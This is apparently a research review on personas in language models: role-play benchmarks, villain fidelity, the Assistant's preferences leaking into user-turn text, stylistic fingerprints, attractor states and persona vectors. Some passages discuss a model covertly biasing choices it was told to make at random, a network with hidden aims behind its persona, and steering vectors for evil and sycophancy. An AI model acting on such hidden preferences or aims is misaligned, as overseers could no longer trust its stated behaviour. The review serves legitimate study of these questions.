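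In each of the five persona interviews, a character answered nine questions, each in two wordings, and a judge model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) deducted marks for contradicting the persona. To pass, a character had to score at least 80 out of 100 on both traits and relationships in four of the five interviews, and not reveal another character's secrets in the first. The pass rate ranged from 66% of characters for Qwen to 83% for GPT-5.5. Average scores ranged from 87 to 96 and typically didn't fall as the story went on. Personas faded in the 102-round conversations of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, but *ANIMASK* repeats the full persona in every prompt, which probably explains the difference.

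### Scoring one decision

The judge read each replay round by round and picked out 3,846 choices with consequences. Of these, 2,824 belonged to characters that had passed the interviews, and the main results use only those. The judge gave each action one of five labels, ordered by how hard the character pushes:

- Yield: the character gives way, drops a plan or complies under pressure.
- Hold: it waits, watches or puts off acting.
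- Press: it pursues its goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
- Oppose: it openly refuses, accuses or makes a demand, without threatening harm.
- Cross: it crosses a line through force, threats, coercion, theft, deception or rule-breaking.

Three quantities describe each decision d. The first, the implied set I(d), contains the labels that the judge says the persona supports, without having seen the action. It always includes the best-fitting label, called the persona's call, and sometimes one neighbouring label. The second, y(d), is the label of the action the character took. The third, y⁰(d), is the label of the default action, which the same model takes when the sentence "You are a character in this story" replaces the persona. The basic facts about the character and the story so far stay in the prompt.

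Two measures combine these quantities:

adherence = share of decisions with y(d) in I(d)

efficacy = share of decisions with y(d) in I(d) and y⁰(d) ≠ y(d)

Adherence counts every action that suits the persona, whatever produced it. Efficacy counts only those whose label changes when the persona is gone.

In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job in Lady Isolde's manor and want to be paid and leave. Isolde orders Caspar into the foyer and Nell into another room. Caspar, played by GPT-5.5, refuses to be separated from Nell, which the judge labelled "oppose". His persona puts protecting a trusted companion above his own comfort, so the implied set contained only "oppose". Without the persona, the model had Caspar walk towards the foyer while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press". The decision therefore counts towards both adherence and efficacy. If the model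 had also refused by default, the decision would have counted towards adherence alone.

### How often the persona changes the action

Adherence ranged from 0.80 for Kimi to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. Efficacy was 0.07 for Gemini and between 0.16 and 0.18 for the other five models. The gap between the two measures is large because the model's default action was already among those the persona implied in 72 to 81% of decisions, depending on the model. The characters mostly did what suited their personas, but the model would have acted about as forcefully without a persona.

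In the remaining quarter or so of decisions, the model's default did not suit the persona. The choice followed the persona in 54 to 68% of these under five of the models and in 36% under Gemini. A character could follow the default in these decisions and still describe itself perfectly in interviews. Isolde's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and when Claude played her she affirmed this in every interview, scoring 100 for traits. Yet at one decision that called for force she chose a more cautious option, as the model also did without her persona. In general, a character's interview score for traits did not predict how often its persona changed its actions, with rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09. However, average trait scores were all between 93 and 96, which leaves little room for a correlation.

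Efficacy probably understates what the persona does. The rerun deletes the persona from one decision but keeps the story so far, which the model wrote with the persona in place. If Caspar has been protecting Nell for twelve rounds, a model can infer his loyalty from those rounds alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the true share of decisions changed by the persona lies between efficacy and adherence. The assumptions are that whenever the persona changes an action, the new action suits it, and that whenever the persona makes no difference, the rerun reproduces the same label. Under these assumptions, the true share for GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 17% to 86%, so the low efficacy figures don't show that personas matter little.

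The second assumption is also doubtful, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and may choose differently on a second try. Repeating each decision with the persona left in would measure how often that happens. Without this control, even efficacy may not be a strict lower limit.

In one experiment, an agent's memory affected its behaviour about as much as its persona did. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) exchanged the personas and memories of two simulated agents, one of them authoritarian. It measured behaviour on a scale where 0 is the population average and 1 is the most extreme point the authoritarian agent reached. Replacing only that agent's persona shifted its behaviour by 0.22, and replacing only its memory shifted it by 0.24. The experiment covers one pair of agents, but if memory generally matters this much, deleting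 only the persona removes perhaps half of the character's influence.

Other experiments confirm that personas can change choices. *THEATRON* (2026) tests whether models keep making trading decisions in character, with personas such as an overconfident investor and one who follows the crd. When every persona's prompt included an example decision to buy, the personas still made different decisions, although the example influenced them too.

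The amount of detail in a persona also matters. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to predict which of two designs real customers will respond to. For subscriptions, accuracy was 0.80 with full descriptions of shopping behaviour, 0.65 with no persona, 0.40 with one generic shopper and 0.30 with demographic details alone. A persona with little detail can therefore make predictions less accurate than using no persona. The personas in *ANIMASK* are several pages long, so a lack of detail is unlikely to explain the low efficacy.

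### A ceiling or a pull towards the middle

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona determines who the character is, while the model determines how far the character will go. Their main evidence is the results at each level of the scale, which the table pools across all six models. The last column is 100% minus the percentages for matching and weaker actions.

| Persona's call | Share of decisions | Default matches call | Action matches call | Action weaker | Action stronger |
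|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 59% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 66% | 69% | 3% | 28% |
| Press | 52.9% | 80% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 70% | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Cross | 17.5% | 66% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Characters acted more mildly than the decision called for in 20% of cases that called for crossing a line, but in no more than 3% of those that called for yielding, holding or pressing. This gap does not by itself show a ceiling on how forcefully characters act, because "cross" is the top of the scale and any miss there has to be too mild. Misses were more common at the bottom of the scale, where characters acted too forcefully in 33% of the decisions that called for yielding.

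Weighting each row by its share of decisions gives a different picture from Zhang and colleagues'. The default actions lean towards caution, being weaker than the call at about one decision in six and stronger at one in ten. With the personas in place, characters acted less forcefully than the call at about 7% of decisions and more forcefully at about 10%. Adding the persona therefore removed more than half of the cautious departures and left the forceful ones about as common. The data fit a pull towards "press", the ordinary pursuit of a goal, at least as well as they fit a ceiling.

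Errors by the judge would produce the same pattern. If the judge sometimes decides that a persona implies "cross" when it implies "oppose", a character that follows its persona perfectly will seem to fall short. The judge agreed only moderately with the majority of three human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.54), and the humans agreed with one another no better. Adherence was somewhat lower at high-risk decisions (0.77 to 0.83) than at low-risk ones (0.80 to 0.96). This suggests that stakes make a difference, but adherence also falls when a character goes further than its persona implies.

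Whatever its source, the limit is soft. Zhang and colleagues describe the probability of action a, for a model with persona c and history h, as a product of two weights:

π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h)

Here q is how strongly the persona favours the action, and w is the model's own tendency to produce it. As an invented example, suppose a persona gives a threat a weight of 0.8 and a polite demand 0.2, while the model's own weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Both products are 0.16, so the character threatens half the time, rather than the 80% that the persona's weights alone would give. The model would rule out an action for every persona only if w were zero, and that would be a bound in the sense defined earlier.

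The models do not give zero weight to crossing a line in general. When the persona called for it, characters played by GPT-5.5 crossed the line 64% of the time, and those played by the other five models did so 79 to 87% of the time. With the persona deleted, the models still crossed it in two thirds of these decisions. But the "cross" category includes both concealing a key fact and violence, so a model could have a high overall rate and still never write some of these actions.

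### Why so many stories stall

The replays also settle their central tension far less often than the originals. The judge rated every story from 1 to 7 on how close that tension was to being settled, and 39 of the 40 originals ended at 6 or 7, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18%). On a separate measure, only 7 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses.

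Not every unfinished story is a sign of caution, since 118 replays ended in a standstill but another 102 ran out of rounds while the story was still moving. The instructions may also have encouraged the models to wait, because they allow caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting and de-escalation whenever these suit the character, and rule out adding drama for its own sake. Someone writing a short drama, by contrast, has to bring the plot to a conclusion. Each story has only one human ending for comparison, so the difference partly reflects how published stories usually end. The replays were darker and colder than the originals mainly in the Chinese scripts, most of which end happily.

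To test whether the personas cause the stalling, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 replay all 40 stories without them. None ended with a goal achieved, 27 stalled, and the central tension was on average 0.57 points further from the original than in the replays with personas. The personas therefore moved the stories forward, at least for GPT-5.5.

A more serious gap in the controls is that Zhang and colleagues never replaced the world model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as they acknowledge. If it seldom lets a character's action resolve anything, stories will stall whichever model plays the characters, and all six models will appear to share a disposition. The comparison of individual decisions is less vulnerable to this problem because the action and its default start from the same situation and instructions.

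Three of the study's co-authors checked the single judge more thoroughly by labelling samples without seeing its output. On the actions taken, the judge agreed with the human majority better (kappa 0.71) than the humans agreed with one another (0.51). For the type of ending, both figures were only 0.29, so the scores for central tension are better evidence than the counts of endings. In a sample chosen to contain many disagreements, efficacy was 0.18 when computed from the human labels and 0.25 from the judge's, so if anything the judge attributes too many changes to the persona.

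### Whose caution it is

When one sentence replaces the persona description, the model is still a trained chat model, and Zhang and colleagues describe its behaviour as the assistant default placed in the character's situation. The experiment therefore compares an assigned persona with the default one rather than with no persona. If the default behaviour persists under the assigned persona, the cause could be a disposition of the network that affects every character, or it could be the Assistant persona influencing the role, as might happen under the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues.

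Comparing a model at different stages of training helps to separate these explanations. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) scored a model's role-play before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others. The gap in overall score between moral and immoral characters widened from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The score for fidelity to the character fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral characters and rose from 15.9 to 16.7 for moral ones. Immoral characters' overall score still rose slightly because they improved on other criteria. At least part of the difficulty therefore comes from the training that shapes the Assistant. The comparison cannot show whether the gap that existed before preference training came from pre-training, because the model had already learned to follow instructions by then.

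### Playing immoral characters

If models are cautious in every role, they should play villains least faithfully. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang et al., 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt described the model as an expert actor, and a judge model deducted points for anything out of character. Average fidelity was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

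The largest drop in role-play quality comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Among villains, models played hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness worst. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it as a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a guarded battle of wits. Yi and colleagues report that models often replace manipulation with open aggression, which does not look like caution.

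Replacing deception with an open insult would look like caution in *ANIMASK*, because deception counts as "cross" and an open insult only as "oppose". When GPT-5.5 was called on to cross a line and didn't, its actions were split evenly between "oppose" and "press", so about half of its apparent restraint was open confrontation.

Models may also play villains poorly because they lack the skill. Subtle manipulation may be harder to write than courage, and a lack of skill could also explain Reusens and colleagues' results on antagonistic personas. Yi and colleagues found that models did not play villains better when they reasoned first, and that a model's rank on a general chat leaderboard was a poor predictor of its rank as a villain. Neither result rules out a lack of skill, since a chat leaderboard does not test fiction writing.

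Jun and colleagues control for how hard each character is to play by rewriting the same characters with the opposite morals. In scenes with several characters, making moral characters immoral lowered the scores of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 22 and 20 points, while making immoral characters moral raised them by only 3.5 and 1.8. Part of this asymmetry may come from the rewriting, which could make any character less coherent. If rewriting lowers scores equally in both directions, the change of morals accounts for about 13 points in Qwen and 11 in DeepSeek. Immoral characters also scored lower in single interviews, but one of the five criteria there was control of toxicity, so answers may have lost marks for portraying a vicious character convincingly.

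A model's choices in character are more direct evidence of its values than how well it plays the role. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a value assigned to the role conflicts with ordinary morality. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the role's value least often, in 13% of decisions, and GPT-4.1 most often, in 59%. Five of the 17 models chose the role's value more than half the time, although Lai and colleagues conclude that models systematically default to the moral option.

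The dilemmas may also overstate how often the models resist a role. GPT-4o generated each role's value to oppose the moral one, whether or not it suited the person described. One role is a community leader who connects her neighbours and reports local problems, but her assigned value is to put personal gain above the community. Qwen2.5-7B had her protect the community, which counts as a failure to follow the role even though it fits the rest of her description. Lai and colleagues also did not run the dilemmas without a persona, so their results don't show how often the role changed the choice.

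The tendency seems to vary between models from the same developer. GPT-4.1 favoured the role's value in 59% of dilemmas and GPT-5.1 in 25%, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 51% and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 23%. Fine-tuning can also remove the tendency, at least partly. When Lai and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on answers that favour the role, both chose the role's value more often in all eight categories of role.

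It is not yet known whether some models are consistently more cautious than others across characters. Their fidelity rankings show little consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro played moral paragons best but came fourth with villains, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was above average with flawed but good characters and below average with villains. But fidelity is partly a skill, so rankings for caution could be more stable. *ANIMASK* can't be used to rank the models on caution because the six versions of each story diverge as soon as the characters start to act, and the models then face different decisions. A direct test would give all six models the same fixed point in a story and the same series of personas, from gentle to ruthless, and compare how forcefully each one acts.

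## Preferences and habits of wording when the model writes as someone else

Nearly all the results so far come from replies in which a model plays a character on request. The Assistant persona could be influencing those replies, much as an actor's own manner can show through a role. It should have less influence on text outside its own turn, such as the user's side of a conversation. Researchers can test this by having a chat model continue an unfinished user message.

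### A coin toss in the user's message

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a user's message and had it write the rest. The user says a coin toss will decide between calculating the probability that two dice add up to 7 (heads) and writing a program to help poison a city's water supply (tails). The message stops just before the user reports the result.

Since nothing suggests that the coin is unfair, heads and tails should be about equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The other 11% of continuations gave neither result, so Marks and colleagues rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1:

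P(preferred outcome) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

To rule out the possibility that the model simply writes "heads" more often than "tails", *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) paired each of five tasks that the model prefers with each of five that it disprefers. Each pair appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped, which made 50 prompts. Across these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a substantially higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near 50%, so the bias came from post-training. This is surprising because, as the paper points out, developers normally train a model only on the Assistant's lines and include the user's lines as context, so training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting coin tosses that lead to tasks it prefers.

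The evidence comes from the model's developer and covers one model. The 50 prompts reuse the same ten tasks. In the water-supply example, the less preferred task is also the harmful one, so the result could reflect a general avoidance of harm rather than a preference between tasks.

### Other text outside the Assistant's lines

Marks and colleagues also found that post-trained models avoid certain extremely harmful content in documents that aren't formatted as a chat. The models change the subject, although no Assistant is present to refuse.

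Most other text outside the chat format reads like a base model's. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook's stored data and continued the file. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar within the chat format, answering a message that contained only a programmer's placeholder with many lines of Python code. The Assistant's preferences therefore don't shape everything the network writes, and the coin toss is one of a few known cases where they shape text outside the chat format.

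### What could lie behind the personas

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from a network with aims of its own to a simulator with none, that explain these exceptions differently. Researchers call a network with its own aims a "shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and picture the Assistant as its mask. If this view is right, the network favours the dice problem because it has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. The same preferences could then surface whichever character is speaking, and in unusual situations the network might stop playing a character altogether. Marks and colleagues count the base-like text outside chats as evidence against strong versions of this view, because the text shows no sign of coherent goals.

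A more modest possibility is a mechanism, called a router, that only selects which persona speaks. A model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to a livelier persona when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The model would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. With a router, the text would always sound like some persona, with occasional switches between them. A router doesn't easily explain the coin toss, since a different user would still be tossing a fair coin.

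Marks and colleagues compare a simulator without aims to an operating system running programs. Adding a content filter to the simulator would explain why none of its characters produce dangerous text, but the filter would not create a bias between two harmless tasks. To explain the coin toss, the filter would have to suppress the harmless word "tails" because of the request that results from it.

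Under the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits could also appear in other voices, because post-training has made those traits more likely in everything the network writes. If so, the bias should follow the Assistant's ranking of tasks, including harmless ones, and change when further training changes that ranking. Marks and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the network has learned to write stories where events turn out as the Assistant would like. This would bias events that no character controls, such as dice rolls or the weather, as well as what characters say.

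They don't think the data strongly favour any of these views. An agent with the Assistant's preferences and a simulator that leaks them would produce the same coin tosses. Replacing the Assistant in the conversation with a villain who prefers the harmful task could narrow down the possibilities. If the coin then favoured that task, the bias would come from whichever persona is due to reply. If it still favoured the dice problem, either fixed aims in the network or a lasting influence of the Assistant could explain it.

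### Later evidence on leaking preferences

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* uses the same coin-toss test, with one harmless and one harmful task in each pair. It also measures the Assistant's preference between the two tasks during the Assistant's turn. This preference predicted which pairs produced the most bias in the user's message, with a positive relation in all six comparisons on instruction-trained models. This result fits leakage better than it fits a filter that treats all harmful requests alike. However, making a task more harmful could both reduce the Assistant's preference for it and trigger a filter more strongly, so pairs of harmless tasks would be a better test.

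When safety isn't at issue, a model's preferences can still bias choices it is told to make at random, at least when it speaks as the Assistant. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 had to choose between activities at random and ignore any preferences. Its choices still correlated with its preferences at 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a computer clock and to 0.14 when it could use a coin-flip tool. With the clock, it often decided which activity a given time would select only after reading the time. The preference scores may partly reflect what the model considers best for the user, in which case the bias would be a misguided attempt to help. Because the model chose as the Assistant, the experiment doesn't show that its preferences persist when it writes as someone else.

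Other characters' preferences can also influence the Assistant's. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training a model on stories in which a helper's body language suggests that they like or dislike working on spreadsheets. The Assistant adopted the helper's preference and extended it to related tasks. It chose a logic task over one about comfort media with 61% probability after stories about a helper who likes spreadsheets, and 32% after stories about one who dislikes them. This leakage happens during training, whereas the coin toss shows leakage in a model whose training is finished.

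### Whether the Assistant's preferences carry over to assigned personas

If an agent with stable preferences lay behind every persona, the Assistant's choices might help predict a villain's. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included real user requests, maths problems and harmful requests. They used these choices to calculate a utility for each task, a score that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. Telling the model it was a helpful assistant hardly changed these scores, which correlated at 0.975 with those from prompts that named no persona.

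Assigned personas changed task preferences much more. Of 15 personas tested on a sample of 500 tasks, only an evil one had utilities that correlated negatively with the Assistant's. The correlation was −0.146 in the main comparison, so a linear fit to one set of utilities would explain about 2% of the variance in the other. The evil persona's preferences were therefore nearly unrelated to the Assistant's, rather than opposite to them. This model's task preferences clearly vary across personas, but several of the prompts state which tasks the persona enjoys, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences that a persona leaves unspecified.

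The preferences differ, but the network may still represent them in a similar way. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's activations x:

estimated utility = w · x + b

The probe's weights w define a direction in the activations, and b is a constant. Both were fitted using only the Assistant's choices, and the probe was then applied to activations recorded under the evil persona. Its estimates correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, whereas a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have correlated at about −0.146. For every pairing of the seven personas in the main comparison, a probe trained on one persona predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's own utilities did.

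Steering experiments suggest that this direction influences the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other, the average probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to about 95%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. This worked under all six personas tested. It could make even the evil persona choose a helpful task, so the direction doesn't just make the model follow its persona more closely.

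These results are evidence that an internal representation is shared across personas, but not that one set of preferences lies behind them all. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set and found no clear sign of one. Each probe's estimates leaned towards the persona it was trained on. This is evidence against an agent whose preferences distort every role, but the test would not detect an agent that always acted its roles faithfully. The shared representation may also exist only in certain models. In the larger Qwen 3.5 122B, the same steering methods did not produce a similar effect, and probes did not transfer between the default Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

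### Recognising a model by its wording

A model's writing style may persist even if its preferences change with the persona. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and had it identify the source of the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four base models, accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

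GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred phrases such as "according to the text". Sun and colleagues trained new classifiers on versions of the answers they had altered, to find out what else distinguishes the models.

| Version of the text | Accuracy, five chat models | Accuracy, four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
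| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 44.7% |

A classifier can identify a chat model from word choice alone most of the time, as the result for shuffled words shows. Accuracy also remains high after translation, which replaces every English word, so the models must also differ in the content they include. Some distinguishing feature survives each change, but the table doesn't show whether it is the same one each time, because Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version.

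The experiments that identified models by their wording didn't test role-play. Asking four open-weight models for short answers lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%, but neither request gave the models a character to play. In the conversations studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, characters used different word patterns from the plain model, although these differences faded. To test persistence directly, experimenters could train a classifier on the models' ordinary answers and apply it unchanged to the same models playing pirates and villains. High accuracy would mean that the wording persists across personas, while accuracy near 20% would mean that the classifier recognises only each model's Assistant persona.

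Fine-tuning can largely remove these differences. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart then fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also trained two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. So a model's recognisable wording depends heavily on whose text it was trained to imitate.

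### Where conversations between models settle

A weak tendency may become easier to see when a model talks to itself, because each reply can reinforce the last. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and finally to exchanging symbols. Researchers call this an attractor state, a pattern of behaviour that a conversation tends to settle into from different starting points.

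Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. When both debaters ran on the same model, replies from different models started out similar and then moved towards different regions. The same pattern appeared when neutral discussants replaced the supporter and opponent, so it didn't depend on those roles. This is a mild test of persistence, however, because all three roles are polite debaters.

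Their main measure of separation is less convincing than it looks. For model A, it divides the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of the nearest other model, B, by the spread of A's own final replies. Ko and Geiping take any value above 1 as a sign that the models occupy separate regions. If W(A) and W(B) are the spreads of the two sets, and D is the distance between their centres, the score works out as

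S(A) = (W(A) + W(B) + D²) / W(A)

This score is above 1 whenever B's replies vary at all, even if the two centres coincide. Two models with identical distributions would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. Better evidence comes from the plotted paths and from repeated runs that ended in similar places.

A judge model also scored the models' behavior on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, well above any other model. Grok 4.1 scored 0.12 for agreement, compared with 0.84 for Nvidia's Nemotron.

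Pairing different models shows whether these habits withstand a partner's influence. Let s(A) and s(B) be the points where each model ends up when debating itself, and m the point where A ends up when debating B. Ko and Geiping measure the pull on A as

α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

A value of 0 means that A does not move towards B's usual end point, and 1 means that it moves the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Random variation inflates these figures somewhat, because s(A) appears in both differences, so a model that varies between runs will seem to move even if its partner has no influence. Partners do seem to have real influence, since the judge's scores show that models commented on the conversation more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating themselves.

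Assigned opinions were less stable in some models than in others. GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive during the debate, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which studies text passed repeatedly between models, reports that fine-tuning can change an attractor's position and strength.

### Whether a habit of wording is a trait of character

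A habit of wording is a trait in the broad sense used so far, but a character trait in the everyday sense should also help predict what the model will do. Someone who often says "certainly" isn't necessarily confident, and a classifier can recognise GPT-4o by that word without measuring its caution or honesty. Frequent agreement is closer to character because it affects whether the model challenges a partner's bad idea.

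Differences between models can also be more than a general habit of answering. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses models' ratings of words by splitting the rating of word i by model j on attempt k into four parts:

rating(i, j, k) = τ(i) + β(j) + ι(i, j) + ε(i, j, k)

Here τ is the part of a word's rating that the models share, β is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, ι is the model's particular deviation on that word, and ε is random noise. The shared part explained 32.1% of the variance. A model's own deviations on other rating scales predicted its deviations on a given scale better than other models' deviations did. This consistency is stronger evidence of individuality than a favourite phrase, but a model's distinctive ratings of words may not affect how it acts.

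Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned models would be good for testing how wording and character are connected. Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after training on the same dialogues, but nobody has yet shown whether their preferences between tasks also converged. If those preferences stayed different, wording would be a poor guide to a model's dispositions.

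## How personas and traits are represented inside the network

Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations that tracked its task preferences under several personas, even though the preferences changed. Other researchers have sought similar directions for dozens of traits and hundreds of characters. Their results bear on whether the representation of a trait stays the same when the character changes and, separately, whether the level of the trait does.

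### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed an automated way to find a direction for any trait that someone can describe in words. Take sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The model answers the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one telling it to be sycophantic and the other telling it not to be. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't follow the instruction. The next step is the subtraction described earlier for rudeness, which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write as

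v = h⁺ − h⁻

Here h⁺ is the average activation at one layer for answers that show the trait, and h⁻ is the average for answers that don't. Subtracting h⁻ from h⁺ largely cancels out whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves the persona vector, v.

If a new answer has activations h, its position along v is

z = (h · v) / |v|

For steering, the formula is

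h ← h + αv

A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative α should weaken it. Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, concentrating on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Steering changed these traits in the expected directions, so the vectors causally affect behaviour.

The same vectors also tracked trait changes from both prompting and fine-tuning, even though only fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. When prompts encouraged or discouraged a trait, the position of the model's activations along the vector just before it answered correlated with the answer's trait score at 0.75 to 0.83. After fine-tuning, the distance the activations had shifted along the vector correlated with the strength of the trait at 0.76 to 0.97.

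Trait vectors work better for some traits than for others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compares how strongly a prompt calls for a trait with the model's position along that trait's vector. The fit was good for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.73 to 0.90. R² was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination.

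The fine-tuning correlations also need a control, because fine-tuning shifts activations whatever it teaches. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) covers 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned to show a different trait. About half the length of each version's activation shift lay along a single direction common to all 24. Even with that common part removed, behaviourally opposite traits did not shift the activations in opposite directions. Movement along a persona vector after fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect fine-tuning in general, and researchers need to compare it with the movement from unrelated training.

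### Directions that form before the Assistant does

If post-training created the persona vectors, they would be specific to the Assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 snapshots from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so they had it continue text about a character named Alex, who intends to cause harm. They used similar texts for sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

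The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherently. The traits developed at different times. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens (pieces of text), whereas humour was only beginning to emerge by the end of pre-training. Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chat model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training creates these representations and that post-training mostly changes how strongly the model expresses them. In OLMo, steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective only after preference training. The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were similar.

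However, "the same direction" is a loose description here. Researchers compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pre-training, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the early vectors partly overlap with the later ones, but most of each early vector points elsewhere. Different vectors can have the same effect, so successful steering doesn't show that two vectors are the same. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) proved a result of this kind.

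### A map of 275 characters

Characters combine many traits, so Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters, using the 275 roles and three models described earlier. In each role, the models answered 240 questions chosen to bring out differences in character, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. With five prompts for each role, this produced 1,200 answers per role. The models also gave 1,200 answers as themselves, some with no instructions and the rest with neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself".

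Averaging the activations over a role's answers gives a role vector. Lu and colleagues made separate vectors for answers that were fully and only partly in character, which left them with between 377 and 463 vectors per model. They then subtracted the average of all these vectors from each one, a step that *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) writes as

ṽ(p) = v(p) − (1/n) Σ v(p′)

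where v(p) is the vector for role p and the sum runs over all n vectors. The results form a cloud of points around zero. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which such a cloud spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on.

Just 4 of these components in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B explained 70% of the variance between roles, even though the space has thousands of dimensions. The components mostly describe differences between characters, and they explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 answers from ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

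Only the first component was nearly the same in all three models. It ranged from roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and trickster. Lu and colleagues calculated how closely each role aligns with the component in each model, and these loadings correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Agreement was weaker for later components. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but less than 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. On the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was almost unrelated to theirs.

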